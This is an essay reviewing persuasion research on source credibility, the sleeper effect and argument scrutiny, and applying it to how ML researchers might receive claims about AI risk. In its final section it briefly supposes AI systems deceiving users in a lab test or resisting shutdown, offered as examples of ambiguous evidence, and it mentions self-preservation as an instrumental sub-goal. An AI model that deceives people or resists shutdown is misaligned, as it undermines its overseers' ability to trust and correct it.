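# Source credibility and identity-protective cognition in persuading scientists about AI risk

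## The question and the basic concepts

Source credibility is an audience's judgment of how far it can believe a speaker. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, most famously in Carl Hovland's group at Yale University. They usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker seems able to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker seems willing to tell it). Identity-protective cognition is judging evidence in a way that keeps one's beliefs in line with those of a group one values. Research on it is newer, and the legal scholar Dan Kahan turned it into a theory of how people perceive risk. Both concepts bear on a practical problem in AI safety, which is how machine learning (ML) researchers respond when somebody tells them the technology they work on could end in catastrophe.

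In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is an AI risk claim, meaning one that says advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Suppose an ML researcher (anyone who publishes or does technical research in machine learning) reads the statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, while a colleague reads it signed by a retired admiral. If one takes it more seriously than the other, the difference could come from a reasonable judgment about which signatory is more likely to be right, or from a feeling about which one belongs to their group.

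Something close to this happens in practice. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories included Hinton; Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author; Mike Mullen, a retired US admiral; evangelical leaders; the musician will.i.am; and Prince Harry. The report in Fortune (2025) opened with Harry and his wife Meghan, and later mentioned the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. An ML researcher could easily have seen the same 30 words presented as Hinton's warning or as Prince Harry's. But because all the names came out together, nobody can tell from the reaction what any one of them contributed.

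### Knowing, honesty and belonging

Hinton knows how neural networks function, he appears to mean what he says, and ML researchers regard him as one of their own. A source can have any two of these properties without the third, but people conflate them because they occur together in famous scientists. A team that trains language models might hear the same claim about AI risk from three people. A philosopher who has read the technical literature for fifteen years knows the subject and is sincere, but is an outsider to the team. A popular computer vision researcher from the next office is sincere and accepted as a peer, but has never read a paper on the risk in question. A senior engineer on the team knows the subject and is accepted as a peer, but exaggerates because she wants a larger budget.

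Audiences do notice such differences, at least between knowledge and honesty. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) gave 137 participants a short blog entry about a neurology study and descriptions of six people who might have written it. Participants rated each person on seven-point scales. A student three semesters into a medical degree scored 3.80 for expertise and 4.62 for integrity. A research neurologist whose colleagues had reported him for withholding inconvenient findings scored higher for expertise (4.75) but lower for integrity (2.40).

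The ratings were not independent, though. Another research neurologist, whom participants knew as a supporter of open data, scored 5.90 for expertise, more than a point above the one who hid his findings. A speaker who loses an audience's trust seems to lose some standing as an expert too. Hendriks and colleagues also measured benevolence, the sense that an expert means well by others, and found that it correlated closely with integrity. In the usual two-part scheme, trustworthiness covers both.

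Shared group membership is harder to classify. *A Social Identity Analysis of Climate Change and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors* describes an experiment in which a scientist gave people information about recycled water. When she stressed that she lived in the same region as they did, participants who identified strongly with the region supported the scheme more. Living there didn't qualify her in water treatment, but it might be a fair reason to trust her, since she would presumably be drinking the water too. Similarity can also make people like a speaker, which is different from finding her credible. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* lists similarity among the causes of liking, along with good looks and familiarity, but describes a credible communicator as one who knows the topic and lacks ulterior motives.

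The concept of honesty also needs refining, because a sincere and well-informed speaker can still be biased. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) gives the example of a politician who keeps defending his own party's plainly disastrous policies. Listeners learn that he is biased towards his party, so they expect him to praise its successes too. If they had concluded only that he was unreliable, they would expect him to be wrong about the successes as well, and so to criticize them. Such a bias can come from one-sided information or poor reasoning, without any wish to deceive. An ML researcher might therefore discount the views of both an AI company's employee and an AI risk campaigner as biased, without thinking either of them a liar.

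### Peers and outsiders

A peer is a speaker whom ML researchers recognise as a working member of their field, whatever that speaker thinks about AI risk. An outsider is a speaker they do not recognise as a member, even if that speaker is an expert in something else. Hinton, who warns of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who puts its probability at effectively zero, are both peers to most of the field.

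"Peer" and "outsider" both describe a perception, so the same person, with the same CV, can be a peer to some ML researchers and an outsider to others. The field is wide enough for this to happen often. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while the safety researchers in the sample were less familiar with harder concepts from empirical machine learning. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A safety researcher who publishes at the big ML conferences may therefore be a peer to a theorist who has read her proofs, but an outsider to an engineer who judges people by the systems they have built.

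So a peer may also know little about AI risk. ML researchers tend to specialise in one branch of the field, and being skilled at computer vision does not mean knowing what a much more capable system might do. An ML audience may credit a peer with expertise in AI risk when his expertise is only in a neighbouring subject.

Peer and outsider are best understood as ends of a continuum, with many people in between. Javdani and Chang (2019) saw the difference between mainstream and less mainstream economists the same way in *Who Said or What Said?*, although they sorted well-known economists into two categories to keep their experiment simple.

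### Changing only the name

To find out what a name contributes, researchers run a source-label experiment. They take one text and prepare copies that differ only in the source label, which is the name or description of the author. They ask participants for their opinion on the matter, let chance decide which copy each person reads, and then ask again. With the admiral and Hinton as the labels, the effect of the name is

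effect = (after − before, under Hinton) − (after − before, under the admiral)

where each term is a group average. If agreement rose by 0.5 points under Hinton's name and by 0.2 under the admiral's, the name would account for 0.3 points. The 0.2 points that both groups share would belong to the text, or to the mere fact of asking twice. Hovland and Weiss (1951) already had the essentials: they controlled the source themselves and asked for readers' own opinions without mentioning it.

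Participants have to be assigned at random because people otherwise choose what they read. Researchers who pick up an essay by Hinton may already have been worried, so if they end up more worried than the admiral's readers, that doesn't show that his name persuaded them. Athey and Imbens argue in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) that experimenters can eliminate this selection bias because they control who gets which treatment. They also quote the economist Angus Deaton, who denies that randomised experiments deserve special status, and they concede that experiments can't answer many questions. Experimenters can also check whether random assignment produced similar groups. *Who do we follow online?* randomly gave participants one of eight labels for a health message, including a parent, a doctor, a health influencer and an AI chatbot, and found no significant differences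 in background characteristics between the eight groups.

Randomisation also lets a researcher estimate the effect of the label by asking for opinions only once, after the reading, because the groups start out alike on average. Asking beforehand as well makes the estimate more precise, and it is the only way to see whether any participant's opinion changed.

One of two common problems is that participants doubt the label. In the experiment in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people debated a conspiracy belief with a chatbot that some of them thought was a human, such as a journalist or a student of communication. The chatbot used the same prompt in both conditions. Confidence in the conspiracy belief fell by 5.88 percentage points more under the human label. But the researchers had excluded 87 participants who doubted that they were talking to a human, and excluding people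 after random assignment can undo the balance it created between the groups. The researchers recognized this risk and compared the participants they had excluded with those they had kept.

The other difficulty is that a real name carries several properties at once. If Hinton persuades better than the admiral, the reason could be his knowledge, his fame or his membership of the field. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, "24hr Nation", and varying only its reputation. Some participants learned that it had won an award for independence and others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award". The same approach would work for comparing peers and outsiders. A study could invent an author and tell some readers that the author is an ML researcher and others that the author is an economist, while holding everything else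 about the author constant.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment in which ML researchers all read the same AI risk claim. We can therefore only infer how they would respond, using evidence from other audiences and less direct evidence about ML researchers themselves.

### How large is 0.25 SD?

Experimenters measure opinions on different scales, so they often express an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. They divide the difference between two group averages by the SD of the answers, and the result is usually called Cohen's d.

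For example, Javdani and Chang showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries the same 15 statements but randomly varied the author named for each, so one economist might see Adam Smith's name where another saw Karl Marx's. Replacing a mainstream author with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, from an average of about 3.6, or by roughly 0.25 SD. Agreement would fall by the same amount if about one in four answers moved down one step, say from "agree" to "neutral", and the rest stayed the same. The share of answers that were "agree" or "strongly agree" fell by about nine percentage points.

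If answers follow a bell curve and the averages of two groups are 0.25 SD apart, a random person from the more favourable group will be more favourable than a random person from the other group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the averages were the same. Among adult men, 0.25 SD of height is a little under two centimetres, which is hard to notice between two individuals but clear in the averages of two large groups.

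The gap between the human and AI labels in the chatbot experiment was 0.30 SD, which is ordinary for this research, if somewhat small. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) in which source credibility changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 SD right after the message. An effect of this size will rarely turn a firm sceptic into a believer, but nine answers in a hundred is still a lot in an evenly split group.

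### Liking, agreeing, believing, acting

A message can succeed in four ways, and researchers do not always mean the same one by "persuasion". Readers can like the message or its author. They can agree with the message, though they may have already agreed before reading it. They can change a belief, so that they answer the same question differently after reading. And readers who are ML researchers can change what they work on.

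Javdani and Chang measured economists' agreement only once, so their result does not show whether any economist's view of the economy changed. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess measured both trust in the source and opinions on policy. A bad reputation lowered trust in the invented outlet by about half a point on a five-point scale, but they found no evidence that it affected how well the outlet's article on short-time work, a fairly unpolitical subject, persuaded readers. They found some evidence of an effect on persuasion for gun control and trade, where opinions were more partisan.

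Field recorded AI experts' opinions before and after a short reading. Participants rated a text by Russell highest, but no reading changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence that their beliefs could not be changed, because only 87 participants continued past the reading, and they were spread over four texts. A study that measures opinions once needs about 250 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. The texts also differed in content as well as author, so Russell's high rating may have had little to do with his name.

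Evidence on behaviour is the scarcest, and what exists is discouraging. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* tested reliability labels shown beside news sources in people's browsers and tracked what they read. On average the labels didn't change reading habits, false beliefs or trust in the media, although the people with the worst news diets seemed to improve. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports little direct evidence that a credible source on a food label changes what consumers do. Choosing a different snack takes little effort, whereas an ML researcher who changes fields gives up collaborators, and perhaps funding and years of accumulated skill. A researcher could therefore like an essay on AI risk, agree with it, and even double their estimate of the danger without changing what they work on.

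## Expertise and trustworthiness of the speaker

Research on source credibility began with wartime propaganda. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and two colleagues showed US soldiers an Army orientation film. The film changed opinions less among soldiers who thought it was meant as propaganda than among those who thought it was meant to inform. But soldiers who distrust films may be harder to persuade of anything, so in a study at Yale a few years later, Hovland and Walter Weiss controlled the source themselves.

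### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, prepared short articles on four then-controversial questions: whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for the steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas by 1955. For each question, one article answered yes and another answered no, using much the same facts. Each article could appear under a name that students trusted or one that they didn't. For example, an article on submarines came either from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or from Pravda, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party.

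The participants were Yale students in a history course. In what looked like a general opinion survey, they first answered the four questions among many unrelated ones and rated a long list of sources for trustworthiness. Five days later, an experimenter posing as a guest lecturer gave them booklets containing one article on each question. Each article ended with the name of its source, which was trusted for two of the articles and distrusted for the other two. The students gave their opinions again straight after reading and, without warning, four weeks later. Attendance was voluntary, and only 61 of the 223 students who took part were present all three times, so the main results come from those 61.

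The table gives the net change in opinion, which is the percentage of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion minus the percentage who moved away from it. The percentage beside each source is the share of students who rated it trustworthy beforehand.

| Question | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change at once (trusted / distrusted) | Net change after four weeks (trusted / distrusted) |
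|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | Medical journal (95%) | Picture magazine (6%) | 23 / 13 | 16 / 20 |
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer (94%) | Pravda (1%) | 36 / 0 | 20 / 14 |
| Steel shortage | Government planning bulletin (81%) | Anti-labor columnist (17%) | 23 / −4 | 11 / 12 |
| Future of cinemas | Fortune magazine (89%) | Film gossip columnist (21%) | 13 / 17 | 3 / 10 |
| All four | | | 23 / 7 | 12 / 14 |

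Across all four questions, opinions shifted toward the source's position immediately after reading in a net 23.0% of cases (28 of 122) when readers trusted the source and 6.6% (8 cases) when they distrusted it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred experiments.

The effect of source credibility varied widely by topic. Oppenheimer persuaded more than a third of his readers and Pravda persuaded none, but on the future of cinemas the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune. That reversal amounts to about one reader (a net five out of 30 against four out of 31), which is too small a difference to support a theory. Perhaps students assumed that a film columnist would know about cinemas, whatever they thought of her honesty. Hovland and Weiss did not investigate why the topics differed.

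Students learned about the same amount from trusted and distrusted sources. On a four-question quiz about the facts in each article, they averaged 3.36 correct answers when the article carried a trusted name and 3.26 when it carried a distrusted one. Students who read an article attributed to Pravda therefore understood it but were less willing to believe it. The source also affected how they judged the reasoning. Among students who had disagreed with an article's conclusion beforehand, 50% thought the facts justified it when the source was trusted and 37% when it was not. Among those who had agreed beforehand, the figures were 72% and 51%. Prior opinion thus affected students' judgment of the same article about as much as its named source did.

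Like most experiments that use real names, this one can't show which property of the source produced the effect. Oppenheimer knew more about atomic engineering than the editors of Pravda, American students had reason to think him more honest, and he was on their side in the Cold War.

### Does a good name help, or does a bad name hurt?

Hovland and Weiss also had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they acknowledged that they could not tell whether Oppenheimer had made the submarine article more convincing or Pravda had made it less so. They suspected that most of the difference came from readers rejecting the untrustworthy sources.

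Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets, some of which included people who read the message without a source. A credible source made a message only 0.09 SD more persuasive than no source, and the margin of error included zero. A discrediting label (usually a poor source, but sometimes a note saying the message was false) made it 0.32 SD less persuasive. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that readers take an unnamed author to be credible until they learn otherwise.

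People who read a discredited message still agreed with its position 0.19 SD more than people who had read nothing. A speaker's bad reputation therefore removed much of a message's influence but did not, on average, turn people against its conclusion.

If ML researchers react similarly, adding a respected peer's name to an unsigned AI risk article would help less than one might hope, while adding the name of somebody they distrust could make it noticeably less persuasive. But 88% of the data sets came from university students, and most of the messages were about issues that hardly affected them. A student reading about antihistamines has no reason to distrust an anonymous author, but an ML researcher reading that their work could kill everyone may well start out suspicious. A respected name would then have more distrust to reduce.

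### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss found that the trusted sources' advantage had disappeared after four weeks. Net opinion change had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3% for the trusted sources and risen from 6.6% to 14.0% for the distrusted ones.

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted message. Hovland and his wartime colleagues coined the term after finding that an Army film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They proposed that people forget the source faster than the content. A soldier might discount a film at first because he thinks it is propaganda, and later remember the arguments but not where he heard them.

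This explanation didn't quite fit the Yale students, because many of them still remembered the source. Four weeks later, 55% of those who had disagreed with a distrusted source could name it when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed the weaker explanation that people stop spontaneously connecting the source with the content. A student who thinks about submarines a month later remembers some reasons for thinking they are feasible, but doesn't think of Pravda unless somebody mentions it.

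This predicts that reminding people of the source should bring the original difference back. Herbert Kelman, one of Hovland's students, designed an experiment to test it, as Shepard recounts in *Carl Iver Hovland*, and he and Hovland published it in 1953. They reminded some participants of the speaker before collecting their delayed opinions. The difference between the good and bad sources reappeared in this group, though it had faded among participants who got no reminder.

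Other researchers began to doubt that the sleeper effect existed. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) noted that by the early 1970s about three quarters of the social psychology textbooks on their shelves treated it as an established fact. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* reports their seven experiments, with 656 participants, in which the effect did not appear. Participants watched a videotaped argument, for instance against the widespread use of penicillin, from a source such as a "nature therapist" who opposed modern drugs. Their opinions barely changed over the next two weeks, although the experiments were large enough to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale.

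Gillig and Greenwald then reviewed the earlier studies and found that none since the wartime research had reported a statistically significant rise in a distrusted source's influence. Trusted sources, however, had reliably lost influence. Since researchers usually tested whether the two trends differed, a steep fall for the trusted source could produce a significant result even if the distrusted source's influence did not change.

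In their experiments, half of the participants heard counterarguments before the message. The usual pattern, in which a trusted source loses influence over time while a distrusted source's influence holds steady, did not appear in that half, although the difference between the two halves was not statistically significant. ML researchers who have argued about AI risk for years already have counterarguments, so they may resemble this half more than they resemble students hearing about penicillin for the first time.

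Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis shows where both sides had a point. On average, influence fell by 0.23 SD under credible sources and rose by 0.08 SD under discrediting labels. But opinions also rose by 0.08 SD among people who had received no message, so the average rise was not evidence of a true sleeper effect. It did appear, at about 0.25 SD, when two conditions were met together:

- People learned of the reason for doubt after they had taken in the message.
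- They were able and motivated to think about the message, because they had encountered it more than once, already knew the subject, or had something at stake in it.

These conditions make sense if the message and the label push opinion in opposite directions. People first have to absorb the arguments, which requires attention. The label then has to cancel most of the arguments' effect, so that opinion can shift back toward the message when the label fades. If people learn first that the author is a crank, they may not listen, or they may listen, like the arguments and stop caring about the author. In either case, the label hasn't suppressed an effect that could return later.

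Even under good conditions, distrusted authors benefited less than the phrase "sleeper effect" suggests. Much of the rise came from experiments in which a note after the message said that its conclusion was false. When the message was instead discredited by naming an untrustworthy source, the average rise was only 0.02 SD. It was 0.09 SD when the source was named after the message, but the margin of error again included zero.

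An outsider therefore has little reason to expect that ML researchers will forget who made an argument and remember its merits. Their knowledge of the subject and their stake in it make this more likely, but they usually see the author's name before they start reading, and in a public controversy they keep seeing it. Hovland and Weiss themselves expected no sleeper effect when people cannot think about an issue without thinking of the person who argues for it, and AI risk has several advocates who are that closely associated with it.

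### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

Calling a speaker untrustworthy can mean two things. *Generality of the Causal Inference Mediation of Opinion Change* (Wood, 1978) describes an earlier experiment by Wood, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken that distinguished between them. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul.

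The researchers told some participants that the speaker had previously been affiliated with environmental interests and told others that he had been affiliated with industry. This gave participants a reason to expect a knowledge bias, meaning that his background had distorted his view of the facts. The researchers also varied his audience, which consisted either of company workers or of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. This gave participants a reason to expect a reporting bias, meaning that he would shade what he said to please his listeners, whatever he privately believed.

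Both biases made the lawyer less persuasive when his pro-environment speech matched his background or his audience's views. He was more persuasive when he had an industrial background or spoke to company workers. Participants considered the lawyer with an environmental background sincere, but thought his background had skewed his judgment. They considered the lawyer who spoke to environmentalists insincere, because he was telling them what they wanted to hear.

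Eagly, Wood and Chaiken argued that a speaker's persuasiveness depends on why listeners think he took his position. He might have taken it because of his background, because of pressure from his audience, or because the facts support it. If his background already explains why he favours the environment, his speech tells listeners little about the facts. If his background should have made him favour industry, the facts become the most plausible remaining explanation, and listeners find him more persuasive.

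Wood tested this reasoning again with 288 female undergraduates. They read interviews with a student called Jim H., who had strong views for or against unlimited freedom of speech and then argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. He always took the opposite side from the reader. When his position on pornography clashed with his general views on free speech, readers thought that the factual evidence had influenced him more and that he was less biased. They did not think he was any more sincere. They also changed their opinions more than readers of the predictable Jim did. (One sentence in Wood's results gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake, since her discussion and her other measures agree.)

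The effect on opinion was weak, however. Neither the surprising Jim nor the predictable one had a significantly different effect from a Jim whose views on free speech readers didn't know. How unbiased Jim seemed and how many of his arguments readers remembered together explained 21% of the variation in opinion change among readers of the surprising Jim, and 10% among readers of the predictable one.

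Knowledge bias and reporting bias call for different remedies. Suppose an ML researcher distrusts a campaigner because she has spent ten years among people who all expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He suspects a knowledge bias, and proof of her sincerity will not help because he would still think she had talked herself into her view. If he distrusts an employee of an AI company because her employer approves her public statements, he suspects a reporting bias. Hearing her say the same thing after she had resigned would help a great deal.

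### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners who reason in this way should be most impressed by speakers who seem to argue against their own interests. The classic example comes from an experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), in which a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites it as a case of a very persuasive speaker whom people would not normally trust. Criminals have a poor reputation for honesty, but this one had no apparent selfish reason to take that position.

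The same logic applies to respectable speakers. In *Individual versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) give the example of a politician who addresses environmentalists. Listeners expect him to take their side because he wants their votes, so if he doesn't, they assume he is telling the truth. Petty and colleagues describe the finding as consistent across studies. Wood lists nine studies between 1942 and 1976 in which speakers who defied expectations generally came across as more honest, expert and impartial and persuaded more people. She adds, however, that the predicted effects did not always appear, possibly because experimenters had failed to create the expectation.

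The principle is hard to apply to AI because listeners who reason in the same way about motives can still have different expectations about what the speaker stands to gain. An experiment on a criminal and the police doesn't have this problem. When the head of an AI company warns that the technology could cause human extinction, some listeners will take this as testimony against interest, since the warning invites regulation and could frighten customers. Others will take it as advertising, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful.

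An academic ML researcher who warns about her own line of research is a clearer case, because she puts her funding and reputation at risk. The principle also helps sceptics, because a safety researcher whose salary depends on concern about AI risk would be unusually believable if he said that one of the main arguments for that concern had failed.

### How large the effect is, and how much it varies

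Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research*, calculated that differences between sources explained an average of 9% of the variance in persuasion among studies with significant findings. In an experiment with two equal groups, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, or a difference of about 0.63 SD. A new experiment would probably find a smaller effect, because the average excludes studies in which the source made no significant difference.

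Kumkale and Albarracín provide a better estimate because they included experiments regardless of the result. Immediately after the message, readers agreed with it more when it came from a credible source than when it carried a discrediting label, by 0.49 SD (95% CI 0.38 to 0.60). In a random pair with one reader from each group, the reader of the credible version would agree more about 64 times in 100. By the delayed test, typically two or three weeks later, the difference had halved to 0.25 SD.

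The 45 comparisons behind the 0.49 SD average varied more than chance can explain, with a heterogeneity score of 80.5 when chance alone would give about 44. Some of this variation comes from how closely people attend to the arguments, and some from the topic, as in the submarine and cinema examples. The effect could therefore be large for one message and absent for another.

Even 0.49 SD may be too high an estimate of the difference between peers and outsiders. Kumkale and Albarracín left out studies in which the supposedly bad source seemed credible, so the bad sources in their average were ones that people clearly distrusted. Few outsiders who write about AI risk are as distrusted as Pravda. For an ML researcher, the contrast between a colleague and a well-regarded philosopher is more like the one between mainstream and less mainstream economists in Javdani and Chang's experiment, where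 the names made a difference of about 0.25 SD.

### Which matters more, expertise or trustworthiness?

Researchers haven't settled whether a speaker's expertise or trustworthiness matters more, partly because so many experiments changed both at once. Gillig and Greenwald compared a leading medical researcher with a "nature therapist" who was less qualified and also had an ulterior motive. Audiences' ratings of the two qualities are also hard to separate. In the studies Wood lists, speakers who argued against expectation often seemed more expert as well as more honest. In Hendriks and colleagues' experiment, a neurologist who hid his findings was rated lower on both.

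There is also a reason to doubt that one ranking could hold for all speakers. A claim is useful to a listener only if the speaker would probably have said something different had the facts been different. This fails if the speaker can't find out the facts, and it fails equally if he can but would say the same thing regardless. Extra honesty does nothing for someone who doesn't know, and extra knowledge does nothing for someone who won't tell. So the component that matters more is usually the one in doubt. (The same idea underlies the Bayesian account of trust, which treats a speaker's words as evidence of varying strength.)

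On this view, ML researchers tend to assume that a well-known peer is technically competent, sometimes too readily, so their judgment of his motives has more effect on whether he persuades them. With an outsider, they would usually doubt first whether she understands the systems at all. A reputation for honesty cannot resolve that doubt, so she would do better to show that she has read the papers.

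## How closely the audience examines the argument

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) recount that by the 1970s, experiments had found that an expert's name sometimes made a message more persuasive, sometimes made it less persuasive and sometimes made no difference. They proposed that a name matters most to people who aren't thinking hard about the argument. Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model.

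### What motivation and ability do

Petty and Cacioppo call careful thought about the arguments in a message "elaboration." People elaborate only if they are both motivated and able to. They are motivated when the issue affects them personally or when they naturally enjoy thinking. Their ability depends on what they already know, how clear the message is and whether anything distracts them.

Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a Treasury secretary who proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults a tax lawyer and works out what he would owe. Another supports the reform because she trusts the secretary. Someone who cares a lot but can't follow tax law may also have to rely on the secretary's reputation.

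The citizen in the library is on what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. He moves towards the proposal if his thoughts about the arguments are mostly favourable, and away from it if they are mostly unfavourable. The citizen who trusts the secretary is on the peripheral route, where a simple cue such as an expert's name can shift her opinion. Without any cue, she keeps the opinion she had. The model predicts that opinions formed on the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and influence behaviour more. If so, a famous person's signature alone is unlikely to make an ML researcher change fields.

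*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) lists mental shortcuts, or heuristics, such as "experts know best" and "my own group can be trusted". People prefer these heuristics because they take little effort, but think systematically when the heuristics leave them less confident than they want to be. For example, an ML researcher who wants to be 60% sure that a paper on AI risk is worth mentioning at lunch may need only the author's name. If she is deciding whether to change her research agenda and wants to be 90% sure, she will have to read the paper.

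People also use a heuristic only if it seems reliable to them. A researcher who thinks nobody can forecast AI will not apply "experts know best" to a forecast, however famous the expert.

In Chaiken's model, people can use heuristics and think systematically at the same time. The source's name and the arguments can both add to persuasion, the arguments can override the name, or the name can bias how people think about the arguments. Chaiken and Ledgerwood contrast this with Petty and Cacioppo's model, which they describe as having two mutually exclusive routes. They seem to overstate the contrast, since Petty and Cacioppo postulate only that cues become relatively less important as scrutiny increases, and that thinking can be biased.

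### An exam next year or in ten years

Chaiken (1980) asked students to read an interview with a university administrator who had either praised undergraduates or disparaged them. The administrator then gave either two or six arguments for a policy, such as switching from semesters to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the issue later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and it made no difference whether they liked him. The other students were more persuaded when they liked him, and the number of arguments made no difference.

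But students can notice that six is more than two without thinking about any of the arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, raised this objection and ran an experiment that avoided it. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was considering policy changes, and that their job was to rate recorded proposals for broadcast quality. Every student heard the same man argue, with eight arguments, that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

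- The change would take effect either the following year, when it would affect the students, or in ten years, when it would not.
- The report behind the recording came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
- The arguments were either strong (for example, that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores elsewhere) or weak (for example, that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job).

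The table shows how favourable each group was to the exam afterwards. One unit is about one standard deviation, and students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| When the exam would start | Arguments | Carnegie Commission | High school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

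When the exam would affect the students, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 units on average and the expert source raised it by about 0.1. When the exam would not affect them, the expert source raised support by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about next year's exam were significantly more favourable than students who had heard nothing. For students facing that exam, strong arguments were almost exactly as persuasive from the high school class as from the Carnegie Commission.

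These numbers come from about 18 students per group. The evidence that expertise mattered less when the exam was relevant was barely statistically significant, while the evidence that argument strength mattered more was somewhat stronger.

Strong arguments also made students see the speaker as more qualified. On an 11-point scale, the expert label raised his rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* suggests that audiences sometimes infer a speaker's expertise from the quality of the arguments, and then trust the conclusion because an expert holds it. The 1981 results are compatible with this explanation. If it is right, an outsider with a strong case for AI risk could earn a reputation for expertise by making it, as long as ML researchers listen closely for long enough.

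ML researchers may not examine an argument about AI risk closely if they think the danger is decades away. Petty and colleagues made the exam in their study irrelevant to students by postponing it for ten years. The comparison isn't exact, because the students would have graduated by then, whereas most ML researchers would still be alive and many still at work. Even motivated researchers may lack the background to assess the argument. Field found that most of the AI experts he surveyed had at most heard of instrumental convergence, which suggests that some would struggle with an argument that depends on it.

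### When the evidence is mixed

The exam experiment suggests that a source label has little effect on people who read carefully. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, found an important exception. As Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the experiment, participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100, that came either from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount store Kmart. The arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two. The researchers told some participants that their opinions would matter a lot and that the machine would go on sale in their area, and told others that individual opinions were unimportant and that it would go on sale elsewhere.

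Participants who thought their opinions were unimportant relied on the source's credibility, whatever the arguments. Those who thought their opinions mattered relied on the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak, although the source's credibility had some additional influence when it matched the strength of the arguments.

When the arguments were mixed, however, the source influenced even the careful participants. The thoughts they listed about the product were more favourable when the description came from Consumer Reports than when the same description came from Kmart, and these thoughts then affected their opinion of the product. The source also affected their opinions directly.

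*The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) reports a preliminary test with a similar result. Psychologists expect sad people to examine messages more closely than happy people do. When a message was ambiguous, a highly credible source biased the thoughts of sad students and influenced their opinions more than those of happy students.

### Arguments about systems that do not exist yet

Arguments about future AI systems leave a lot of room for this kind of bias. An ML researcher who doubts a claim about an existing model can often test it by running the model, but she can't test a claim that a far more capable future system would resist being shut down. She has to rely on analogies, theory and experiments with weaker models, each of which can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

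Suppose a paper reports that a current model deceived its users in a laboratory test. The deception could be an early sign of what stronger models will do or a product of an artificial set-up, and the test alone may not show which. A reader who trusts the authors may think first of reasons why the result would generalise, while one who considers them alarmists may think first of flaws in the set-up. Both have read the paper closely, and they may not realise that the authors' names affected their reading.

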